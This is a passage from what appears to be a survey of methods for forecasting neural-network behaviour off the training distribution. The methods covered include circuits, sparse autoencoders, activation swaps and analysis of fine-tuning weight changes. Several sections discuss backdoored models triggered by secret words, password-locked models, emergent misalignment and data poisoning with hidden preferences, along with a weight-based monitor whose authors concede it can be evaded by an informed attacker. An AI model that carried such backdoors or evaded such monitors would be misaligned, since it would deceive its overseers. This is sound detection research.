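The method did worst on the exam task, where the subjects range from law to algebra and share little except their format. For longer passages in the refusal task, confidence did better than the method, with 0.931 against 0.860, but another version of the confidence score reached only 0.626. Huang and colleagues also point out that someone has to propose the high-level procedure before the method can start, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. AUC-ROC measures only how well a score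 ranks answers. To estimate what share of answers is right, as accuracy estimation methods do, a forecaster would still have to choose a threshold that might not hold after the shift.

### Circuits across formats and image styles

More recently, researchers have tested whether a model uses the same circuit, the parts that contribute most to an output, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English words, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. To find each circuit, they used attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effect of swapping each unit's activation, for all units at once. They kept the 1% of units with the highest estimates.

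Models whose circuit for English words overlapped more with their circuit for digits were more accurate on problems in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, but with only 13 models, the Italian result could be due to chance. The digit circuit also helped predict individual answers, though it predicted wrong answers better than right ones. If a problem in words hardly engaged the circuit, the answer was almost always wrong, but if it did engage the circuit, the answer could still be right or wrong.

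de Varda and colleagues compared the circuit with simpler predictors on one of the models. A good competitor was entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. In English, the circuit explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness and entropy 11.9%. In Spanish the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%, and in Italian 6.0% and 11.1%. The circuit added some information that entropy lacked, but a forecaster who could have only one of them should take entropy, which is also far easier to compute.

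Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, used circuits to rank 48 image classifiers. Their score compares each class's circuit between sets of images in different styles:

score = average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes.

The score is high if the network recognizes a dog in much the same way in every style and recognizes other animals differently. On a benchmark with four styles, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style left out of training. The best of three measures that compare activations without tracing circuits reached 0.58.

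Banerjee and colleagues prove that the chance of putting two models in the wrong order by score shrinks at least as fast as 1/M, where M is the number of sampled domains (here, image styles). This guarantee applies only to the score. To extend it to accuracy, they assume that a model with higher off-distribution accuracy always has a higher average score, and they support the assumption with the same experiments. The method needs no images from the deployment domain, but the sampled domains must be representative of deployment. It only ranks classifiers, so it can help someone choose between them but can't predict how accurate the chosen one will be.

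### Must a predictive feature be a cause?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behavior, because any other feature may correlate with correct answers only on the inputs where researchers found it. They compared many places in the network and found that a large number predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but only the few where interventions changed the model's answer still did so on altered prompts.

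Li and colleagues reply, in effect, that an internal pattern only needs to correlate reliably with a model's behavior to help predict it. Geneticists can link red hair to a different tolerance for painkillers without first showing how one leads to the other, and a forecaster can use an attention pattern in the same way. Li and colleagues argue that interpretations should get credit for predicting what a model does on new inputs, as well as what happens when someone intervenes on it.

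Part of the disagreement comes from the two groups studying different questions. Li and colleagues compare models and ask which rule each one follows, while Huang and colleagues compare inputs to one model and ask which answers are right. Across models, a head can predict a rule without helping to carry it out if the same training conditions tend to produce both. The head then correlates with the rule as color correlates with the label in the running example, and a different training method could remove or reverse the correlation. Using a trace on a new model therefore requires assuming that the new model resembles the ones already studied, which is the distribution shift problem again, with models in place of inputs. It also requires a collection of models whose off-distribution behavior someone has already measured. Li and colleagues had 270, but the developer of a large language model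 may have only a few comparable ones.

Researchers need only one model to look for causes, which is a considerable advantage, but a cause isn't always a good predictor. Huang and colleagues found early-layer activations that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. Swapping activations can also change an output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. And ablation effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings correlate only weakly, so causal importance on training data may be a poor predictor of importance elsewhere.

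The entropy results suggest that a predictor doesn't have to be a cause. Entropy summarizes the model's output and is not a step in computing it, yet it predicted correctness across formats at least as well as the circuit did. Traces vary a lot in how well they predict, though. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) used attention patterns alone to predict whether a language model's output was correct, and was right only 55% to 70% of the time.

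On this evidence, a trace can rank models or answers well enough when there are similar cases to calibrate it on. Without such cases, knowing a mechanism gives a better reason to trust a forecast than a trace does, and can also suggest which unfamiliar inputs will cause failures.

### An illusion built from a mechanism

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) predicted a failure in this way. They studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives text as a list of numbered fragments, so it cannot see the edge of the page. It has to estimate the current line's length in characters, compare it with the length of earlier lines, and judge whether the next word will fit.

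Some attention heads help measure line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues separately confirmed that the model uses its internal character count. Replacing the activations that represent the count with those for another number could change whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues then examined the heads on a wider range of text. In records of changes to computer code, where the string "@@" marks the start of a section, some of the heads attended to "@@" instead of the previous line break. This suggested that "@@" in ordinary prose might disturb the count, so they inserted it into a sentence about aluminum without changing the length of the line. The heads divided their attention between the line break and the "@@", and the model no longer predicted a line break where one belonged. The researchers call this a visual illusion, by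 analogy with drawings that make people misjudge the length of a line.

As a check, they inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs lowered it much more, and most of those also come from code or act as separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the probability more.

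This is a stronger kind of forecast than sorting models between two known rules, because understanding the mechanism led Gurnee and colleagues to an input that hardly anyone would have thought to test. They still needed data, since they noticed the role of "@@" by examining how the heads behave on code, and they had to run the model to measure the effect. The error they predicted, a misplaced line break, is also harmless and easy to check.

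### A competition on olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that now tests such methods on much larger models and harder tasks. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Entrants to the interpretability challenge receive a mathematical problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. They have to predict whether the model will fail on most versions of the problem with that change.

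The changes include rephrasing, renaming variables, and adding irrelevant information or typos. Mathematicians wrote each solution as a short program, so the organizers can generate new versions of a problem and their answers. In examples the organizers selected, rephrasing one problem reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to 60%, and typos in another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. The organizers planned for 150 training problems and 30 secret test problems. With at least eight models, that gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases.

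Štefánik and colleagues tested two simple methods on one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the model's activations was right in 58.37% of cases, with a spread of 7.5 points across repeated tests, so it barely beat the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that used the model's uncertainty while it wrote out its reasoning was right in 69.23%, with a spread of about 10 points. As in the arithmetic study, uncertainty was at least as informative as what the researchers read from the activations.

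The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists an entry deadline of October 25, 2026 and a workshop on December 11, where the organizers plan to present the results. Entrants may use weights, activations, output probabilities or any other statistic of the model's behavior. A high score alone will therefore not show that internal structure was necessary. Comparing the best methods that examine activations with the best that use only outputs will be more informative.

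## Explanations that fail on new data

An explanation of a network that rests on sample inputs can be right about those inputs and wrong about others. Let f be the network and g a prediction rule based on the explanation, such as a simplified copy of the network or a short procedure. The faithfulness of g on a distribution D is

F_D(g) = Pr over x drawn from D of [g(x) = f(x)].

If a forecaster uses g to predict how often a behavior will occur in deployment, the forecast is off by at most 1 − F_Q(g), where F_Q(g) is the faithfulness of g on deployment inputs. This bound holds because g and f can disagree about the behavior only where their outputs differ. But researchers usually measure F_P(g), the faithfulness on training inputs, which may be much higher.

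This is the distribution shift problem again, with the network's outputs as the labels. It is milder because the weights stay fixed and only the input frequencies change. Anyone with deployment inputs can also get the labels by running the network, then count how often g disagrees with them. Before deployment, though, a forecaster often lacks those inputs.

In the running example, the model that outputs the sign of 0.4·X1 + 1.2·X2 follows the color in training but the shape when colors are faint. The explanation "it outputs the color" therefore has a faithfulness of 1 in training. If colors were that faint in every deployment image, the explanation would be right only when shape and color agree, which happens on 22% of deployment inputs.

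### Simplified copies of small transformers

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic test of this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep, and scored them on predicting closing brackets. After `([{}`, for example, the only possible closing bracket is `]`, so the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. An attention head in the second layer appears to do this. It computes a query for the current position and a key for each available position, all vectors of 32 numbers, and attends most to the position whose key best matches the query.

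Researchers often study such a head through a simplified version of its keys and queries. Friedman and colleagues built working copies of the model with three kinds of simplification:

- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the parts of the keys and queries that lie along a few main directions, which it finds from 1,000 training strings.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries from those strings into groups and replaces each vector with the center of the nearest group.
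- One-hot attention makes the head attend only to the best-matching position. It needs no data.

They then counted how often each copy made the same prediction as the original. On bracket patterns from the training data, with different bracket types filled in, a copy with only four of the 32 dimensions agreed with the original almost 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the copy's predictions differed considerably from it. Anyone who used the copy to predict the original's behavior would have expected errors that the original didn't make.

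The third test used deeper nesting than the training data, and the original was right about 75% of the time. An eight-dimensional copy did poorly on some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. One-hot attention was faithful to the original on the other test sets, but on this one it was slightly more accurate. On deep strings, the original often gave the most attention to the right bracket but too much to others, which one-hot attention corrected. Simplifying a model can therefore make it look better or worse than it is.

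The low-dimensional copies seem to fail because they keep only the strongest features. One strong feature in the keys and queries is whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and when a copy attended to the wrong position, it was usually off by an even number of places. This coarse information is nearly enough for familiar patterns, but new patterns require finer distinctions that the copies lose.

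Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java, simplified one attention head at a time, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. At every level of simplification, the simplified models' predictions matched the originals' more often on Java than on the other languages. The gap was largest for a head that helps copy words from earlier in the file. When they reduced that head to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the predictions matched on 75% of the characters in repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. They found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code.

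One safeguard is to fit the simplification on shifted inputs as well. Friedman and colleagues expect this to help in some cases but didn't test it, and they note that the method can still drop a feature that matters for generalization if the feature is too weak. They compare the problem to early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so researchers could not have discovered what these neurons do with those stimuli.

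Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified only one component at a time. Later researchers have found related problems in other settings. Li and colleagues found that ablation can have different effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings, and the tools researchers use to find features in large language models also depend on the data used to build them.

### Features that depend on the dataset

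The most popular of these tools is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + …, with almost all of the aᵢ(x) equal to zero.

Researchers call the dictionary's entries latents and try to work out what each one means by reading the texts that activate it most.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one on web text and the other on chatbot conversations. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. The table shows how much of the variance in the activations each autoencoder explained.

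| Training data | Tested on conversations | Tested on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The loss was about six points, but it was much larger for refusal, a concept that matters for safety. The model has a "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. A single latent from the conversation autoencoder reconstructed this direction at least as well as 32 latents from the web-text autoencoder. One of the web-text autoencoder's three most important latents for refusal responded mainly to line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

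Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so dedicating a latent to them does little to reduce the autoencoder's training loss. This is a problem for forecasting because the concepts that matter off-distribution may well be rare in the autoencoder's training data, and an average score hardly changes when the dictionary lacks them.

Their safeguard is to train the autoencoder on data from the domain of interest. This worked in their test, but they tried only one small model and trained one autoencoder per dataset. The forecaster also has to know the domain in advance. More encouragingly, the dictionary depended more on the data than on the model. An autoencoder trained on the activations of the base model (before chat training) on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

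The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data with known features and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

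If a sparse autoencoder's latents correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should pick up fewer accidental correlations than a linear probe, which uses all of the activations. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the classifiers' training data. The classifiers that used latents did worse than linear probes. Partly for that reason, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

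Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that sparse autoencoders occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of those methods gave no consistent improvement. Simple methods also achieved similar results in finding spurious correlations, a task for which autoencoders had seemed promising. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studies whether a model recognizes that a question is answerable. There too, probes beat autoencoder features within each domain, and the features transferred inconsistently to other domains.

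Linear probes performed well under distribution shift in the Google DeepMind study, but Huang and colleagues' probes lost most of their advantage over chance when only the currency symbol changed. The only safeguard with much support is to test a probe on several deliberate shifts and compare it with simple alternatives, but this doesn't cover shifts that nobody thought of.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results mostly concern concepts researchers already had in mind, and that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown ones. A forecaster could use them to decide which unusual inputs to test. This search could still miss concepts that are rare in an autoencoder's training texts, because its dictionary may not contain them. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a follow-up to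 Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, also considers more ambitious work on sparse autoencoders reasonable, but says this is different from thinking that the current versions work well.

### Maps that can find any algorithm

Interventions seem to offer better evidence than a dictionary, since they test whether changing an activation has the effect that an explanation predicts. In the price task, Huang and colleagues swapped activations along a set of straight directions. A network might store a variable in a more complicated form, however, so it is tempting to allow other kinds of swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens without any restriction. Let φ be an invertible function, which they call an alignment map. A swap then has three steps:

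1. Compute φ(h_base) and φ(h_source) from the activations in two runs.
2. Replace some coordinates of φ(h_base) with those of φ(h_source).
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to the result and let the network continue from there.

An algorithm matches the network if every such swap changes the answer as the algorithm implies. Straight directions correspond to a linear φ. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it.

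The theorem assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, that different inputs produce different activations, and that each layer has, for every possible output, an activation that leads to it. The network also needs enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order. These conditions suggest why the result holds. A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. An unrestricted φ⁻¹ can map that combination to an activation that makes the network give the required answer, so a successful swap is not evidence of how the network normally computes.

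This also happened in an experiment where a small network had to classify two pairs of vectors as alike if the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the intermediate comparisons seemed much harder to find in the third layer than in the first two. With flexible maps, they appeared almost perfectly in every layer. But the most flexible map also gave the expected answer in over 80% of swaps on untrained networks with random weights.

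Sutter and colleagues found more extreme results on the names task, where Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to give the name that was not repeated. Flexible maps matched a simple algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy, even though untrained models cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely.

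Ordinary held-out testing did not expose the problem because the test sentences, though new, used the same names as the sentences that had trained φ. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the flexible map remained perfect and the linear one did fairly well. A small distribution shift was enough to separate a real match from a spurious one. This is encouraging, but they tested the safeguard on only one task and one size of model.

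Restricting φ to linear maps is another safeguard, but it requires a reason to believe the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. A perfect map may also be impossible to learn. For one algorithm in the first task, swaps on new inputs gave the expected answer only about half the time, even with a flexible map. The map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not the full set of 1.28 million.

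### Swaps that activate a dormant direction

Swaps along a single straight direction can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that simply copies its input. For input x, its three hidden units and its output are

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The third unit carries the signal from input to output. The first is disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

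If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping h₃ gives hidden values of (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. The inputs differ in the disconnected unit, h₁, and the swap moves half of that difference into the dormant unit, h₂. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores its input along this direction.

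This can easily happen in the feedforward layers of transformers. In GPT-2 Small, each of these layers computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected from the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names in the names task came first. They searched in a feedforward layer that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds, each swap removed. If a swap removes more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

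| Swapped part | Preference removed | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feedforward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feedforward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

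Most of the feedforward direction's effect depends on a part that can't influence the output in normal use. The residual stream has no fully disconnected part, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part of its direction that three important later heads don't read, and most of the effect remained. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feedforward layer's weights with random numbers. Their test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so the check that revealed that Sutter and colleagues' maps were spurious would not have been enough here.

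They recommend searching in the residual stream and confirming a direction's role by other means, such as removing its disconnected part. The residual-stream direction in the table passed these checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive. Identical directions would score 1, and random directions would score about 0.03.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, part of the h₃ direction is disconnected too, because increasing h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, swapping from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Under this test, h₃ would therefore count as an illusion, although that unit carries the signal.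 Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial in this small network, because a rotation of the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions, but they argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix components that do different jobs.

Wu and colleagues also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. They consider the feedforward direction a failed search because it changed only 4.2% of answers, and they warn that the log-odds measure can exaggerate small effects. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often share a signal, so three components that each removed about half of the preference would be enough to change the answer.

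When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got similar numbers, about 4% in the feedforward layer and 70% in the residual stream. The two groups agree on where the model keeps the information and mostly disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word for the weaker effect. A forecaster who required swaps to change most answers would have rejected the feedforward direction without settling that argument.

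The dispute is harder to settle for facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions along which swaps made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts, so it may represent only "give this answer". They recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones. Their new experiments use the names task, so they don't show whether doing this would remove the effect for facts.

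Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if replacing its value with others that occur under a given distribution hardly changes the output, but some other value would change it substantially. A direction that is dormant in training may therefore become active in deployment. This can't happen in the copying network, because the first layer sets h₂ to zero for every input. In a large model, a successful swap shows how the later layers would respond to an activation, but the forecaster still has to find out whether any deployment input produces that activation. To make an estimate without assuming anything about untested inputs, the forecaster would have to work this out from the weights.

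## Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning from weight changes and from training data

An early attempt to forecast from weights used summary statistics of the weights and didn't try to explain how the networks worked. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 30,000 small image classifiers on each of four datasets, with random choices of optimizer, learning rate and other settings. They reduced each network's 4,970 weights to 56 numbers, such as the mean and variance of each layer, and trained a second model to predict accuracy from them. On new networks from the same collection, its predictions had an R² of 0.98 or higher, compared with about 0.93 for predictions from the training settings alone.

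The predictor did worse on other collections of networks. Unterthiner and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well it ranked networks. τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It was at least 0.85 when the predictor was fitted and tested on networks trained on the same dataset, 0.60 to 0.80 when the test networks were trained on a different dataset, and 0.28 to 0.59 when they were larger and had another design. A τ of 0.28 means the predictor put about 64% of pairs in the right order.

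A weight statistic can correlate with accuracy in one collection of networks because of how they were trained. For example, accurate networks often had a wide range of biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. Biases started at zero, so a wide range may only reflect how far training had moved the network. The range would then be of little use in a collection where every training run succeeded. Weight statistics also don't determine behavior. In many networks, dividing one layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 changes the statistics but leaves every output unchanged.

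### Singular vectors of the weight change

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, narrows the problem to predicting what the further training changes. A forecaster can subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, or try to predict the change from the new data without looking at the weights.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the first approach. If a layer multiplies its input activations a by a matrix W, fine-tuning changes the result by ΔW·a, where ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base one. Any matrix can be written as

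ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The u's are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, as are the v's, and both are called singular vectors. Each term multiplies the component of a along vᵢ by σᵢ and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. The first few u's are therefore the directions in which fine-tuning can change the output most.

Zhong and Raghunathan use them to monitor a model:

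1. Take the top 20 u's from each of two matrices in every layer.
2. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model, and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
3. Flag a new input if any of its similarities falls outside the recorded range.

If ordinary inputs keep coming from one distribution, the newest of n inputs has the highest or lowest value along a given direction with probability 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, or 2% for 1,000 directions and 100,000 inputs. This guarantee no longer holds if the distribution of ordinary inputs shifts.

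They tested the method on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. They also tested models that developers had fine-tuned to forget a topic, such as Harry Potter, and counted how often the method flagged questions about that topic. LoRA, in the table, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only small add-on matrices.

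| Fine-tuned models | Relevant conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four trigger types | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor by LoRA, a fifth trigger type | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor by training all weights, three trigger types | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor by poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Forgotten topics, three models | 36%, 91% and 95% | 0.7–1.8% |

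Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. When they trained a similar model with rare trigger words, the method flagged 53% of prompts before the model began its reply, up from 27%. By the end of the reply it had still flagged only 70%, so common words probably explain just part of the failure. They concede that the method is not robust to an attacker who knows about it.

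The monitor detects a trigger only when someone uses it. To look for new behaviors before deployment, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had a language model describe what the most extreme conversations for each direction had in common. For Qwen 2.5, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama 3.1. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The weight analysis correctly predicted that Qwen would use emoji most, but not that OLMo would use them far more than Llama.

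OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so they can be compared with the directions found in its weight changes. Mathematics appeared in 4.8% to 7.7% of the sampled examples but only 1.5% of the directions. Politics appeared in 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples and in none of the directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic may not be enough to change a model's behavior, and note that OLMo solves only 8.5% of a standard set of school mathematics problems. The method may also have missed some changes, and they recommend testing behavior directly.

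### Weight arithmetic and descriptions in words

A singular vector comes without a label. Weight arithmetic starts from a trait that someone has already named. In Fierro and Roger's version, which Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, also tested, one copy of a model trains on responses that show the trait and another copy on responses that show its opposite. The direction for the trait is

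w = θ₊ − θ₋,

where θ₊ and θ₋ are the weights of the two copies. If the weight change from some other fine-tuning run has a high cosine similarity with w, that run has probably strengthened the trait.

Researchers have tried this on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. With a few exceptions, similarity to an "evil" direction separated harmful fine-tuning runs from harmless ones. The method doesn't require finding an input on which the model misbehaves, which helps when those inputs are unknown. But it gives only a single number for a trait chosen in advance, and it could miss misbehavior that a model arrives at by reasoning during a conversation.

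*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to describe its own weight change in words. The researchers fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to favor a different topic only when the user's message begins with a secret code. They used 4,660 of the copies to train one adapter, a set of add-on weights that makes a copy answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" They then attached the adapter to the other 100 copies.

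A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the copies directly and 1.38 for guessing the topic from their replies to 20 ordinary questions. It still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training, so it can forecast behavior on inputs it has never seen.

The topic adapter did not generalize well to a different kind of weight change. Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned copies on sets of news stories and asked for the headline that each set shared. An adapter trained on this task scored 4.22, but the topic adapter scored 1.25. The topic adapter's training distribution consists of weight changes, and it is nearly useless outside that distribution. Goel and colleagues hope that more varied training will help. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses a similar method with several categories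 of behavior, including models that answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password.

Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic, but these failed in all 100 test cases for each of five models. They suspect that working out the trigger from the model's trigger detector is harder than activating the behavior, much as it is hard to recover a password from a checker that stores only a scrambled version of it. A forecaster would then know what the model might do without knowing which inputs trigger it.

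### Projecting the training data onto a trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These can be used to forecast the effects of fine-tuning from the training data, with the model's activations used to interpret the data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. The method uses this description to generate responses with and without the trait, and the persona vector v is the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups.

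To forecast the effect of a dataset, compare its responses with the answers that the model would have given anyway:

score = average of v·h(x, y) − average of v·h(x, y₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is the response in the dataset, y₀ is the model's own response before fine-tuning, and h is the activations. A positive score means the data should push the model toward the trait. The forecast assumes that training moves the model roughly in the direction in which the data differ from its current behavior.

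Liu and colleagues tested how well such vectors predict side effects. They trained models on one value at a time, for 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models, and measured how each run changed adherence to 66 values. Similarity between the activation-based vectors of two values had a rank correlation of up to 0.45 with the measured effect of training on one value on adherence to the other. Similarity between written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. Training on one value can affect a second value differently than training on the second affects the first, so no symmetric measure of similarity could have exceeded a correlation of about 0.89.

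Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict how large an effect fine-tuning will have. They average the model's activations over the dataset before fine-tuning, add a multiple of that average to its activations on test questions, and observe how its answers change. Their datasets carry a preference that neither people nor language models could spot in the examples. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favorite.

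| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts are close, the one for Reagan is far too low, and the one for New York is in the wrong direction. Even these figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried multiples from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A forecaster would have to choose the multiple before seeing the outcome.

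### Having a model read the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) predict misalignment without access to activations, so their method also works for proprietary models. They built over 5,000 questions of the form "Will training this model on this dataset significantly increase this kind of misbehavior?", covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior. The test questions used datasets and stronger models that were absent from the forecaster's training data.

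Language models that read a sample of the data and gave a probability did poorly, with an AUC-ROC between 0.48 and 0.65. The best method reached 0.801. It had a language model search the dataset and rate how coherently and how broadly the data encouraged misbehavior. A simple regression then combined these ratings with the target model's initial behavior and with how often that kind of misbehavior had appeared after earlier training runs.

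The probabilities were also fairly accurate. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1, was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases showed an increase, so always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. But Chen and colleagues measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions. Using the forecasts to remove bad training examples clearly helped on those questions, but it was unclear whether it helped in open-ended conversations.

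Chen and colleagues found no sign that models have special knowledge of how training would change them. Models that forecast their own changes scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. A 2026 proposal is to train a model to make these forecasts. Researchers fine-tune copies of the model on many datasets and record how the copies answer questions on other topics. They then put a few examples from one dataset in the original model's prompt and train it to give the answers that the copy fine-tuned on that dataset would give.

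In a preliminary experiment with bad advice in different areas, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to predict rates of misbehavior better than the simple baselines, including in areas held out of training, but a model with half a billion parameters did not. People could also have guessed most of these effects, and the researchers couldn't reproduce any truly surprising generalization in models of up to 14 billion parameters. It is therefore unknown whether self-prediction works for surprising effects, where a forecaster would need it most.

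### Testing in the training domain first

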